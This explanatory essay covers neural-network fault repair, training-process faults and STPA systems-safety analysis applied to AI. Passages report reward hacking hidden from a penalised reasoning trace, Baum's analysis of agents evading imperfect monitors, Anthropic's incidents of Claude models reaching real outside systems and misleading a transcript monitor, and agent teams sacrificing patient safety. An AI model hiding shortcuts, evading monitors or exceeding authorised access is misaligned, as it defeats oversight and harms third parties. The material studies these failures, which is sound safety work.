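| Clothing, further training | 141 | 122 |

Of the 106 photos that Arachne corrected, about 90 showed cats, and of the 98 it caused the network to get wrong, about 51 showed dogs. The repair had mostly made the network more likely to answer "cat". Sohn and colleagues accept this, and describe a repair as a shift in the network's priorities that adds no new knowledge. Arachne changed fewer answers in total than further training did, so they consider it less disruptive, but it spoiled more right answers for each wrong one it corrected, and it left the clothing network slightly worse overall.

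The choice of weights did matter. About 41,000 weights lead into the photo network's final layer, and the 30 repairs of the cat mistake used only 86 of them, some repeatedly. In another test, which targeted one misclassified picture at a time, a search using randomly chosen weights never corrected the network's answer for the target picture.

However, Sohn and colleagues had deliberately caused this network's many mistakes by stopping its training early. The five or so weights were a convenient place to counteract one effect of the short training run.

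Sohn and colleagues also tested Arachne on a fully trained photo network, giving it 20 misclassified pictures one after another. It corrected 15 of them without breaking any of the 200 pictures it used as a check. But accuracy on 5,000 other pictures fell from 72.3% to 70.0%, a loss of about 115 correct answers. The damage varied between repairs. One that stopped the network from calling a horse a car also corrected more than 30 new pictures, and most of the harm it did was to the classification of deer. Another, for a deer that the network had called a bird, disturbed many other classes. Sohn and colleagues recommend such repairs only as a stopgap until the network can be properly retrained.

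### Is there a fault to find?

Sohn and colleagues ask whether a misbehaving network contains a fault at all. They observe that people commit faults when they write code, whereas a network's mistakes "simply emerge" from training, and everybody expects some. They use the word "fault" for convenience and leave the question open. In their tests, a single fault means one type of mistake, such as calling cats dogs. Avižienis and colleagues would call this a type of failure whose cause is still to be found.

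Hashemifar and colleagues argue that a misclassification does not necessarily imply a bug, because no trained network is guaranteed to classify everything correctly.

This is convincing for an isolated mistake by a network that is as accurate as its developers promised. It is less convincing for a pattern of mistakes, because developers can set a standard for those. *FairFLRep* (Openja, Arcaini and colleagues, 2025) treats unequal results for different groups of people as a "bias bug". It cites US employment guidelines under which a disadvantaged group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the favoured group's. Developers can apply this test without deciding which applicants the model should have selected. For example, a hiring model that selects 50% of the men and 35% of the women fails, since 35 is 70% of 50.

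FairFLRep looks for the weights that contribute most to a network's unequal results and changes them, much as Arachne does. In tests on four photo datasets and four tabular datasets, it made networks fairer while preserving their accuracy, and it outperformed Arachne.

Openja and colleagues trace much of the bias to the training data, which has few examples of some groups. They change the weights because retraining is expensive and may not remove the bias unless the training objective includes fairness. Those are good practical reasons to repair the weights, but they don't show that the fault is there.

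All these methods deal with networks much smaller than a modern language model. The largest that Eniser and colleagues tested had 1.25 million weights, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. In language models, researchers often look for a direction instead of a neuron or a weight. The activations at one layer are a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions, and an unwanted behaviour may be associated with movement in a particular direction. Engineers can then subtract the part of the activations that lies along that direction while the model runs.

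This edit can have side effects for a simple geometric reason. Suppose a layer has only two dimensions but represents three features, as the superposition explanation of adversarial examples would allow. Their directions might point 120 degrees apart, like the blades of a wind turbine. Call the directions a, b and c, each of length 1. When only the second feature is present, the activation is b, and its strength along b is 1. Removing the part along a leaves b + ½a, whose strength along b is

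1 + ½ × cos 120° = 0.75.

Deleting the first feature therefore weakens the second and third by a quarter each. In a real layer, which has thousands of dimensions, the damage depends on how much the features' directions overlap. The edit leaves the other features intact only if their directions are at right angles to the deleted one.

### Mistakes in the training program

A supposed fault in the weights is different from a process fault, which is a mistake in the program, data or rewards that produce the weights. A process fault can be as definite as any other programming mistake and still affect every weight.

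Take a training program that adjusts a single weight w to minimise the loss w², so the best value is 0. The slope of the loss is 2w. At each step, the program subtracts the slope multiplied by a number called the learning rate, η, which gives

new w = w − η × 2w = (1 − 2η) × w.

With a learning rate η of 0.1, each step multiplies the weight by 0.8, so a weight that starts at 1 is about 0.00001 after 50 steps. If η is mistyped as 1.1, each step multiplies the weight by −1.2, and it reaches about 9,100 after 50 steps. In a large network, the same typo could spoil billions of weights. Engineers would look for the fault in the training program, since it did not originate in any particular weight.

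Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, measured how well tools find such mistakes. They collected 34 faulty training programs. In 25 of them, an earlier research project had planted a single defect, such as an unsuitable loss function or too few passes through the data. The other nine came from questions on Stack Overflow, where programmers ask for help, and were the only ones in a published set of 58 that the researchers could reproduce and confirm. The researchers left out mistakes in the training data because the tools were not designed to find them.

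The tools mostly monitor a network during training, or inspect its design, for known signs of trouble. The best tool found 31% of the known faults on average. GPT-4, given the program and a short description of the task, found 91%.

GPT-4 had advantages in this comparison. It listed five to ten possible causes each time, which made it easier to include the right one, a researcher matched its answers to the fault types by hand, and it may have seen the Stack Overflow questions in training. Even so, these faults resemble ordinary programming mistakes, which language models are good at finding. GPT-4 also did 82% better than the next-best tool at repairing the programs. Among the conventional repair methods, random changes to the settings often worked better than the most advanced tool from software engineering, and no method did consistently well on the larger networks.

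Kim and colleagues also found that even these faults usually had more than one possible repair. They changed one setting at a time in each faulty program, trained each new version ten times and kept the changes that did no harm. They found an average of 69 alternative repairs for each planted fault and 28 for each real one, all about as good as the known repair or better. One digit-reading program with a wrong learning rate had 240 alternatives. When they also accepted the settings changed in these alternatives as correct answers, the best conventional tool's score rose from 31% to 61%.

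A planted fault still has a definite location, because somebody knows which setting they changed. With a real fault, a programmer can't conclude that the loss function was the mistake just because accuracy recovered after changing it. If several changes would each have prevented the failure, deciding which part was at fault takes judgement, as it did for the Ariane 5 investigators.

### A penalty on the wrong text

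An accident at Google shows how a process fault can affect a language model. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. In training, a model may also learn reward hacking, which means earning the reward through a shortcut that doesn't accomplish the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. A model can avoid such a penalty by no longer mentioning its shortcuts, even if it still takes them.

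Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures for this effect. During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while the number it mentioned fell by only about a tenth.

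In a comparable run where the training process could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. Google takes this as evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. The comparison supports that explanation well, but the run was small and not part of any production model, and two runs can differ by chance.

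This fault is clearly located in the training process, where the penalty was applied to text it should not have covered. Google could identify it without finding the weights that made the model keep quiet, and there may be no small set of weights responsible. Excluding the reasoning from the penalty prevents the problem in later runs but does not fix a model that has already learned to keep quiet, just as correcting the drawings for an infusion pump does not repair the pumps already in hospitals.

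Engineers can retrain a language model with the corrected process. Like the 50 ResNet-50 networks, however, the new model could differ from the old one in ways unrelated to the fault, so its developers would have to test it from scratch.

Some process faults don't come from an accident. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses training in which an agent earns a reward for completing a task and receives a penalty if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose completing the task earns 10 points. An agent that follows the rules succeeds 40% of the time, and one that breaks them succeeds 90% of the time. The monitor catches a violation 20% of the time, and the penalty is 20 points. The average rewards are

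following the rules: 0.4 × 10 = 4

breaking the rules: 0.9 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 5.

Training therefore favours the agent that breaks the rules. A monitor that caught 30% of violations would reduce that agent's average to 3, and training would then favour the agent that follows the rules. But Baum points out that further training can make the rule-breaking agent better at evading the monitor. If it learned to cut its chance of detection back to 20%, training would favour breaking the rules again. Separate training in good behaviour may not be enough either, because an agent that can tell this training from ordinary tasks can learn to follow the rules only during this training.

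Engineers could still call the reward scheme a design fault, but it would be hard to say which part to repair, because the incentive to break the rules comes from the combination of parts. The reward encourages the agent to finish its task, the penalty discourages the violations that the monitor catches, and the monitor may be the best anyone can build.

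## Why do systems theorists study unsafe control instead of component faults?

The rule-breaking in Baum's example results from a combination of parts that each seem reasonable. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) argues that many serious accidents happen the same way. Leveson, one of the two researchers behind the experiment with 27 programs, objects to engineers' common belief that a system is safe if its parts are reliable.

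Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements for a given time under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, unplanned events that cause an unacceptable loss. A chemical plant that delivers its chemicals on schedule for years while leaking poison into the neighbourhood is reliable but unsafe. A machine can also be safe but unreliable, for example if it shuts down harmlessly at every irregularity. The two properties sometimes conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure, so the damage may be worse.

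Leveson concludes that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Leveson therefore considers failure modes and effects analysis, which examines a system part by part, unsuitable for analysing safety at all. Khlaaf also criticises this method.

The argument depends on a narrow definition of failure. For Leveson, a component fails only if it doesn't meet its requirements. If a driver brakes too late to avoid a collision, the brakes haven't failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance. Avižienis and colleagues would often find a fault in the requirements where Leveson finds no failure, so the dispute is partly about words. But Leveson also makes the practical claim that engineers who examine parts one at a time will miss dangerous interactions between them.

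### Forty metres above Mars

Leveson's main example is the accepted explanation for NASA's loss of the Mars Polar Lander in December 1999. To land, the spacecraft had to lose speed in the atmosphere, then with a parachute, and finally with downward-firing engines controlled by software. The software had to shut the engines down immediately after touchdown, because running them longer could damage the spacecraft. It relied on very sensitive sensors in the legs to detect touchdown.

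The legs unfolded during the descent, and the movement produced false signals in the sensors. This was normal for the legs, but the software's requirements didn't mention it. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in a handbook on safety analysis, suggest a reason for the omission, which is that nobody expected the software to be running yet. Its programmers had decided to start it early to spread the processor's work more evenly. The software registered the false signals as a landing and shut down the engines while the lander was still 40 metres up. Under Martian gravity (3.7 metres per second squared), even an object dropped from rest at that height hits the ground at

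v = √(2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 17 metres per second,

or about 60 kilometres an hour.

The legs behaved normally, and the software met its requirements. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident. More reliable legs or software would not have prevented it, just as a more reliable backup unit would not have saved Ariane 5.

An engineer working through the lander part by part might still have found the problem. A false landing signal is an obvious sensor failure to list, and its effect is easy to work out. But the engineer would probably have judged the risk by how often such sensors break, when even working sensors could be expected to give the false signal whenever the legs unfolded.

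### Safety as a control problem

Traditional methods divide a system into pieces, analyse each piece and combine the results. Leveson and Thomas point out that this works for finding the weight of a complicated object. It works for safety only if the pieces behave the same way alone as they do together, with no feedback loops or other indirect effects between them.

Their handbook describes a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose rudder pedals kept breaking, although a certified aircraft used the same pedals without trouble. When a real plane brakes to a halt, its nose dips slightly. The simulator's software left out the dip, so pilots pressed the pedals harder and longer than necessary. The better solution was to change the software, but anyone who examined only the pedals would have bought stronger ones.

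Leveson's alternative is an accident model called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, a controller acts on a process and receives feedback about the results. The controller can be a person, a program or an organisation, and it has to keep the process within safety constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. Accidents happen when control does not adequately enforce those constraints, and a broken part is one of many possible reasons for this.

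Every controller needs a process model, a picture of the thing it controls. A driver has a picture of the traffic, and the lander's software had, in effect, a record of whether the spacecraft had landed. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) cites Leveson's observation that accidents often occur when this model doesn't match the process. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge, Belgium, with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The captain couldn't see the doors from the wheelhouse, which had no indicator light for them, and could only assume that somebody had closed them.

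STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) turns this model into a procedure. Analysts begin by identifying the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss when combined with adverse conditions around it. In the lander example, the loss is a wrecked spacecraft, and one hazard is that the engines are off while the lander is still in the air. The corresponding safety constraint is that the engines must keep running until touchdown.

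The analysts then draw the control structure, a diagram showing who or what controls what and which feedback each controller receives. For each control action in the diagram, they look for circumstances in which it would be unsafe. There are four types of unsafe control action.

| Type of unsafe control action | In the lander |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The software never shuts down the engines after touchdown |
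| Given when it is unsafe | The software shuts them down in mid-air |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The shutdown comes several seconds after touchdown |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The engines brake too briefly to slow the lander enough |

The actual accident could go in more than one row, which doesn't matter as long as it appears somewhere. For each unsafe action, the analysts look for loss scenarios, meaning ways the action could come about. Here they would ask what could make the software register a landing too soon. If they asked the engineers who designed the legs, they would probably learn about the false signals, and could add a requirement that the software ignore the leg sensors until the lander is near the ground.

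This is easy with hindsight, so it matters how STPA performs when the analysts don't already know the answer. Leveson and Thomas report that in many comparisons with fault trees, a version of failure modes and effects analysis, and other established methods, STPA found every scenario the others found and many more, at much lower cost. In some comparisons, the analysts didn't know that the system had already had an accident, and only STPA found its cause.

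These results are impressive, but the report comes from people who developed and teach the method, and they refer readers to presentations at their own workshops for details. A longer list of scenarios also gives engineers more to check, and its length doesn't measure how many accidents the analysis would prevent.

STPA also gives no probability of an accident, which is inconvenient for a regulator deciding whether a design is safe enough. Leveson and Thomas share Khlaaf's objection to treating software failures as random, and extend it to people. Even for hardware, estimated probabilities can be badly wrong. The manufacturer of one aircraft's lithium-ion batteries expected a cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

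But Leveson's own experiment with Knight showed that a wrong estimate doesn't make all estimates useless. STPA can help engineers decide which circumstances to measure, but they still need tests or operating records to learn how often those circumstances occur.

### STPA for learned models

Dobbe applies Leveson's ideas to AI and lists four things that a controller needs: goals that include the safety constraints, the ability to affect the process, the ability to observe it, and a model of it. One example is the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, in which the authorities used a risk-classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. The system could affect those families, but Dobbe argues that it relied on illegitimate data, took no account of what an accusation would do to a family, and had no safeguards. If its designers had treated a wrongful accusation as a hazard,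 they would have had to give families a proper way to challenge one. A more accurate model would have wrongly accused fewer families, but it would not have helped the ones it still accused wrongly.

In another of Dobbe's cases, a Tesla driver died in Florida in May 2016 when the car, on Autopilot, failed to brake for a lorry crossing the road. US investigators found that the automated system could not identify the lorry and that its design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. An engineer could improve the detector, restrict Autopilot to roads where a missed lorry is not a danger, or make it harder for drivers to become inattentive. Someone who tests only the detector would consider only the first of these.

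Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tried STPA on three AI systems. One predicts a dangerous infection in premature babies, one adjusts insulin doses through reinforcement learning, and one generates pictures for artists' storyboards. The method needed only a few adaptations. For the infection alarm, one hazard was a doctor misdiagnosing the patient. One scenario leading to it was the doctor not understanding why the alarm went off, which can happen even when the alarm is right. The diagrams also depend on the hospital's rules. If doctors must follow the alarm, the model partly controls the doctors as well as informing them.

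The results of such an analysis depend on who does it and what they can find out. The lead author carried out all three analyses, and the co-authors reviewed them. The main sources for the infection alarm were a preliminary meeting with the developers and a published paper, while the storyboard analysis drew on eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that their types of scenario are not exhaustive. Other analysts might include different people in the diagram or think of different scenarios, and the procedure has no test for when the list is complete. People also have to write the fault model for a fault-injection campaign, but another team can then repeat the campaign and compare the counts.

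Unsafe control is also harder to analyze when the controller is a learned model. Rismani and colleagues note that developers choose the training data and the network's architecture but don't control what the network learns, and sometimes don't understand it. An analyst can include the controller's process model in a diagram without knowing what that model contains.

### An exercise with an open connection

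*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' real systems. All four happened during security exercises built by the same partner company, in which a model had to find a piece of information hidden on a fictional target's computers. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

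Anthropic didn't use STPA, but its accounts contain enough detail for a rough analysis. The loss is damage to people outside the exercise. The hazard is that a model told to break into computers can reach computers whose owners never agreed to take part. The constraint is that the model must act only on the exercise's own machines.

The control structure has at least two levels. Staff at Anthropic and its partner decide what the network connects to, what the instructions contain and when to stop a run, and they get feedback from logs and transcripts. The model selects the next command and gets feedback from the computers' responses. An analyst could list unsafe control actions at both levels.

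| Type | By staff | By the model |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | Nobody blocks the internet connection | The model doesn't stop when there are signs that its target is real |
| Given when it is unsafe | The instructions rule out internet access that in fact exists | The model sends a command to an outside system |
| Wrong time or order | Staff start the exercise before checking every connection | The model stops only after it has reached a real system |
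| Stopped too soon or continued too long | A run goes on for hours with nobody watching | The model keeps searching after its intended target proves unreachable |

The staff column describes a conventional fault and missing protection against it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July before the company had found the fourth incident, attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with the partner. The instructions set no limits on where the models could search. Checking all internet connections beforehand and watching the logs live would have helped expose the problem sooner. At the time, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their training to behave as intended.

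By September Anthropic had changed its mind, mainly because of experiments on Claude Mythos 5, the model whose behaviour worried the company most. Anthropic took each response the model had received from a computer during the exercise and showed it, without the rest of the transcript, to a separate copy of Mythos 5. The copies classified 79% of the responses as coming from real systems. In its written reasoning during the exercise, Mythos 5 had clearly treated only about 1% as signs of the real internet, described 72% as part of the simulation, and did not address whether the other 27% were real.

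The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Anthropic asked the copies whether the systems were real and had not asked the original model. Still, 79% and 72% add up to 151%, so in at least about half of the responses, the original treated systems as simulated when a copy recognised them as real. The information was available to the original model, but something about its situation led the model to discount it.

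A wrong process model doesn't fully explain the behavior, though. Anthropic replayed the run from a point just before Mythos 5 committed to a harmful plan, and added evidence that its surroundings were real. The model then acknowledged that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, yet it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the evidence. It stopped pursuing the original plan only when told unambiguously that it was connected to a live machine on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

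Reminders about the limits of the exercise also lost their effect quickly. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in the transcript, but 40% of the time when three of its own turns came after it. A prohibition at the start of a long task may therefore be a much weaker control action than it looks in a diagram.

Other models reached the same hazard for different reasons. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that the model had no permission, it went ahead much less often. An analyst who had corrected only the models' beliefs about what was real would have missed Opus 4.7's assumption.

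The lander's engineers could inspect the value that recorded a landing, but Anthropic had no such value, so it read the models' written reasoning, asked them questions and examined their activations. The answers depended on how it asked. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time when asked an ordinary question and 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note. The activations weakly suggested that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. Anthropic now says its July claims about what the models believed were too strong, since it had relied only on what they stated.

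The same problem affects any controller that supervises the model through its statements. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitoring systems, which uses another model to read transcripts, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Testing the monitor only on honest reasoning might not have revealed this weakness.

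Anthropic found no single root cause for the model's bias. It suspects that training in simulated environments may incline models to conclude that they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain. It also trained a version of Mythos 5 on exercises that reward the model for accepting that it can't complete a task. It released a version without those exercises because employees had found it more usable, and now considers that choice a mistake. In a later experiment, more training of this kind lowered the average score for biased reasoning to 2.8 on a scale of 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Training therefore influences the bias, even if nobody can trace exactly how it arose. A complete control structure would include the people who chose which version to release.

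Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet. Cutting them off removes this route to harm, but the model would still tend to discount evidence, which could matter the next time a safeguard fails.

### Nine agents and a missed diagnosis

Even models that behave well alone can produce a worse result together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine that all ran on the same model. In the team, a project manager divided the work into eight pieces, and eight coders each wrote one. The coders couldn't message each other. The researchers tested five Claude models, with about 30 runs for each combination of model and arrangement.

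In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The researchers gave the agents two goals: catch at least 95% of the cases, and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less. The goals are incompatible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so a program has to treat at least 27 people to catch 95% of them. The average cost is then at least

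(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445.

A program that stays within the budget can treat at most 14 patients, and so can't catch more than half of the cases.

The agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice, and teams generally sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

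To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents. Across the five models, single agents caught about 24 percentage points more cases than teams. After the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, the difference shrank to about 4 points, so the behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of it. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility. Agents kept to their own pieces and left problems elsewhere alone, even problems they would have fixed if working by themselves.

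The 84% figure warrants some caution because the model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome. This may have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. Runs in which somebody tested the program may also have differed from the others in ways that the analysis didn't capture.

Experiments that changed the team's organisation are stronger evidence, because the researchers decided which teams got which arrangement. Having agents review each other's work did not close the gap, and a group chat helped only partly and only with some models. In the most reliable arrangement, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole program and made one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. In STPA terms, the original team had no controller responsible for the constraint on missed cases,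 and the safety lead took on that role.

The explanation fits less well for another task, in which agents built a news recommender and had to balance page views against misinformation. Teams again did worse on safety than single agents, by 12 to 17 points with four of the models but by only 3 points with Mythos Preview, which had the largest gap in the sepsis task. Testing, noticing and fixing consistently explained part of the difference for only one model, Opus 4.7. The study also covers only Anthropic's models. Still, it gives a clear example of parts that behave differently together than alone, and Leveson and Thomas expect part-by-part analysis to fail in such cases. An operator could not have predicted how a team would do on one task by testing a single agent or by testing a team on the other task.

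### When the controller has the wrong goal

*Unsafe at any AUC* extends this tradition to AI, and treats even benchmark scores, robustness and alignment as properties of a component. One of its examples is a model that health providers in the United States used to choose patients for extra care. The model used the cost of patients' care to estimate how ill they were. Less is spent there on Black patients' care than on that of white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs, and would have done so even if it had predicted costs perfectly.

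Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, similarly criticizes the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey by 96 experts that focuses on technical fixes. Dobbe argues that people confuse AI safety with model reliability. *Unsafe at any AUC* goes further and rejects questions about risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, particularly when they distract from how interactions among the parts of real systems cause harm.

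A good model is therefore not enough to make a system safe, but a system-level analysis still needs to describe its parts, because models differ greatly in what they do in the same position. Anthropic recreated the security exercise in a simulation and measured how often various Claude models took at least one severely harmful action. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 33%, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 12%. The absolute rates mean little, because an automated tester was trying to provoke such behaviour and any model that said it was in a simulation was right. The differences between models are harder to dismiss, because the instructions and surroundings were much the same. Changing the model changed the result as drastically as changing the team's organisation did in the sepsis task.

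A capable model's goals can also be a source of hazard. Dobbe's first condition is that a controller have goals that include the safety constraints. Designers write a conventional controller's goals, but a learned model's goals come from training and may differ from what its developers intended, as the experiments on goal misgeneralisation showed. Anthropic found no sign in its incidents of a model pursuing anything beyond the assigned task, so the incidents are evidence of recklessness and biased reasoning rather than hidden aims. An analyst can't rule out such aims in other models by drawing a control diagram and would need to run experiments on the models themselves.

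The distinction affects the choice of remedy. Better feedback would have saved the lander, because its software had the right goal but incorrect information about its position. Better feedback would not have helped the CoinRun agents, which ran past the coin although it was in plain view.

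## What can be injected into or around a learned model?

Langosco and colleagues exposed the CoinRun agents' wrong goal by moving the coin, without altering the network. Testers can treat such a change in an agent's situation as an injection and use the ordinary levels as the baseline. They can also falsify a model's answers before the rest of the system uses them, interfere with an agent's tools and messages, or put a mistake into the training process. Some testers train an unwanted behaviour into a model to see whether auditors will find it.

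### Fog, clouds and reworded requests

Anyone who injects unusual inputs has to know the right answer for each one. *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2021) discusses this difficulty, which software testers call the oracle problem. People have labelled only a limited number of photos, and a program that could reliably label the rest would make the network unnecessary.

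Testers usually change a labelled photo so slightly, or so simply, that the label must still be correct. They might adjust every pixel by a tiny amount, rotate the picture or add artificial fog. The change is the injected fault, the original photo and its label are the baseline, and the testers count how often the network's answer becomes wrong.

Artificial fog would quickly reveal that the pedestrian detector fails in fog. It would be much less useful for testing the bear-or-dog classifier, because a filter applied to the whole picture can't replace snow with grass. Limits on how much each pixel can change also rule out that replacement, since a typical limit is 16 steps on a brightness scale of 255 and turning snow into grass changes many pixels by far more.

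Dunn and colleagues therefore used a generative network, which produces a new picture from random numbers and a requested label. In one example, they requested a palace and then adjusted the values inside the network's early layers, which control features such as an object's shape and position. A search program looked for a small adjustment that made the classifier under test label the picture "castle". In the team's earlier experiments, people judged that about 80% of such altered pictures still showed the original class, so about one in five apparent failures may not be real.

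The method produced at least 200 failing pictures for every pair of classes the team tried on EfficientNet-B4, which belonged to what was then the most accurate family of image networks. To check whether these failures came from the familiar weakness to tiny pixel changes, the team showed the pictures to two networks trained to resist such changes. That training protected the networks much less against the generated pictures. They classified 56% and 53% of the pixel-altered pictures correctly, but only 27% and 24% of the generated ones. Doubtful labels can't explain the whole gap, since a perfect classifier would score about 80% even if a fifth of the labels were wrong.

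Tables of data need different disturbances. Yu and colleagues describe JENGA, a tool that inserts missing values, outliers and typing errors and measures the effect on a model's predictions. Other tools simulate sudden or gradual drift. In data drift, the mix of inputs changes, as when the pedestrian detector is moved to a foggier coast. In concept drift, the relationship between inputs and correct answers changes. Something similar happens to the bear-or-dog classifier at the edge of town, where snow no longer indicates a bear.

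For agents, testers can reword a request and check whether the result is the same. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) did this with 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. A program inspected the final state of the system instead of comparing the agent's text with a reference answer. For a flight booking, it checked that the reservation was confirmed and in the right passenger's name. This avoids much of the oracle problem, because two wordings of one request should lead to the same booking.

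Agents running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 155 of 160 runs with the original wording, and in 141 of 160 when Gupta paraphrased the requests, added irrelevant details and inserted corrections partway through. The success rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 95% to just under 89%. Both models are old, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. Gupta also made several changes at once, so it's unclear which of them lowered the rates.

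Input injection tests only the variations that testers think of. A generative network can produce a wider range of inputs, but only those it has learned to generate, and such networks often fail to reproduce parts of their training data. For example, Dunn and colleagues suspect that their network rarely generated lemons surrounded by leaves, so it was poor at testing whether a classifier relied on leaves to recognise oranges.

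### Fourteen missed frames

Testers can inject errors directly into the output of a car's detector instead of searching for inputs that fool it. They assume that something will fool the detector and treat the false output, such as "nothing ahead", as the fault. They then measure whether the car still stops in time, using the same drive with correct detections as the baseline.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) toward a stationary obstacle that its detector can first see from 60 metres away. The car brakes at 6 metres per second squared as soon as it detects the obstacle, and holds its speed when it doesn't. Its stopping distance is

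v² / 2a = 20² / (2 × 6) = 33.3 metres.

That leaves 26.7 metres to spare, which the car covers in 1.33 seconds. If the detector processes ten frames a second, the car can tolerate 13 missed frames but not 14.

| Frames missed at the start | Distance left when braking begins | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 m | Stops 26.7 m short of the obstacle |
| 13 | 34 m | Stops 0.7 m short |
| 14 | 32 m | Hits it at 4 m/s |
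| 20 | 20 m | Hits it at 12.6 m/s |

The timing of the missed frames matters as well as their number. If the car detects the obstacle immediately, slows to 10 metres per second and only then misses 14 frames, it travels 14 metres during those frames instead of 28, and stops with 12.7 metres to spare.

A detector's average miss rate is therefore a poor measure of its safety. For example, two detectors might each miss 10% of frames. The first misses frames independently, so the chance that it misses the first 14 frames of an approach is 0.1¹⁴, or one in a hundred trillion. The second detects nine out of ten obstacles in every frame but misses the tenth in all of them, so the car crashes on one approach in ten.

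Czarnecki and Kuwajima developed a model called STEAM to describe such errors, and a method called MoSAFE to find the dangerous ones. In STEAM, a hazardous error sequence is a particular series of errors over time that leads to dangerous behaviour. A hazardous error pattern describes a class of such sequences, such as "at least 14 missed frames during the approach". Patterns can also describe the car's behaviour, such as braking that is interrupted for at least 1.4 seconds in total.

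MoSAFE works backward from the vehicle to its sensors. Analysts first write equations for the car's motion and its intended braking. They add a switch that can interrupt the braking at any time step, and work out which interruptions lead to a crash. Then they move one component back and find all the inputs to that component that would produce those interruptions, a set computer scientists call a weakest precondition. They repeat this step until they reach the detector.

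In the design Czarnecki and Kuwajima studied, some detection errors never reach the planner, because a tracker between the detector and the planner keeps an object on its list until the detector has missed it for a set number of frames in a row. The tracker makes the exact set of dangerous detector errors hard to write down, so they use a simpler, larger set. This set includes some harmless error sequences, but it contains every dangerous one as long as the equations describe the car correctly.

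In their example, a car approaches a parked vehicle at 15 metres per second, braking gently, and speeds up whenever it detects nothing ahead. Two interruptions totalling four seconds cause a collision at 6 metres per second. A single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment causes a collision at the same speed. Interruptions totalling less than 1.97 seconds never cause a collision. Braking that is 14% too weak throughout is almost harmless because the planner keeps recalculating how hard to brake, and the car overshoots its stopping point by less than 2.5 centimetres.

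They tested the method on complete driving software in a detailed simulator. Their equations, adjusted to that car, predicted that it could safely miss 16 frames in a row, seven that the car could tolerate and nine that the tracker would cover. They intercepted the messages between the detector and the tracker and deleted the obstacle for 23 to 27 frames, running each length 100 times. The car never crashed with 23 missed frames, but it crashed in 17% of runs with 24 and in every run with 27.

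The prediction was wrong in the safe direction, mainly because the equations assumed that the car would accelerate as hard as it could when it detected nothing. Zero collisions in 100 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%, so 23 frames may not be perfectly safe. The 500 runs took seven and a half hours in total on a desktop computer. Czarnecki and Kuwajima estimate that injecting random sequences, without equations to identify which ones mattered, would probably have taken orders of magnitude more runs.

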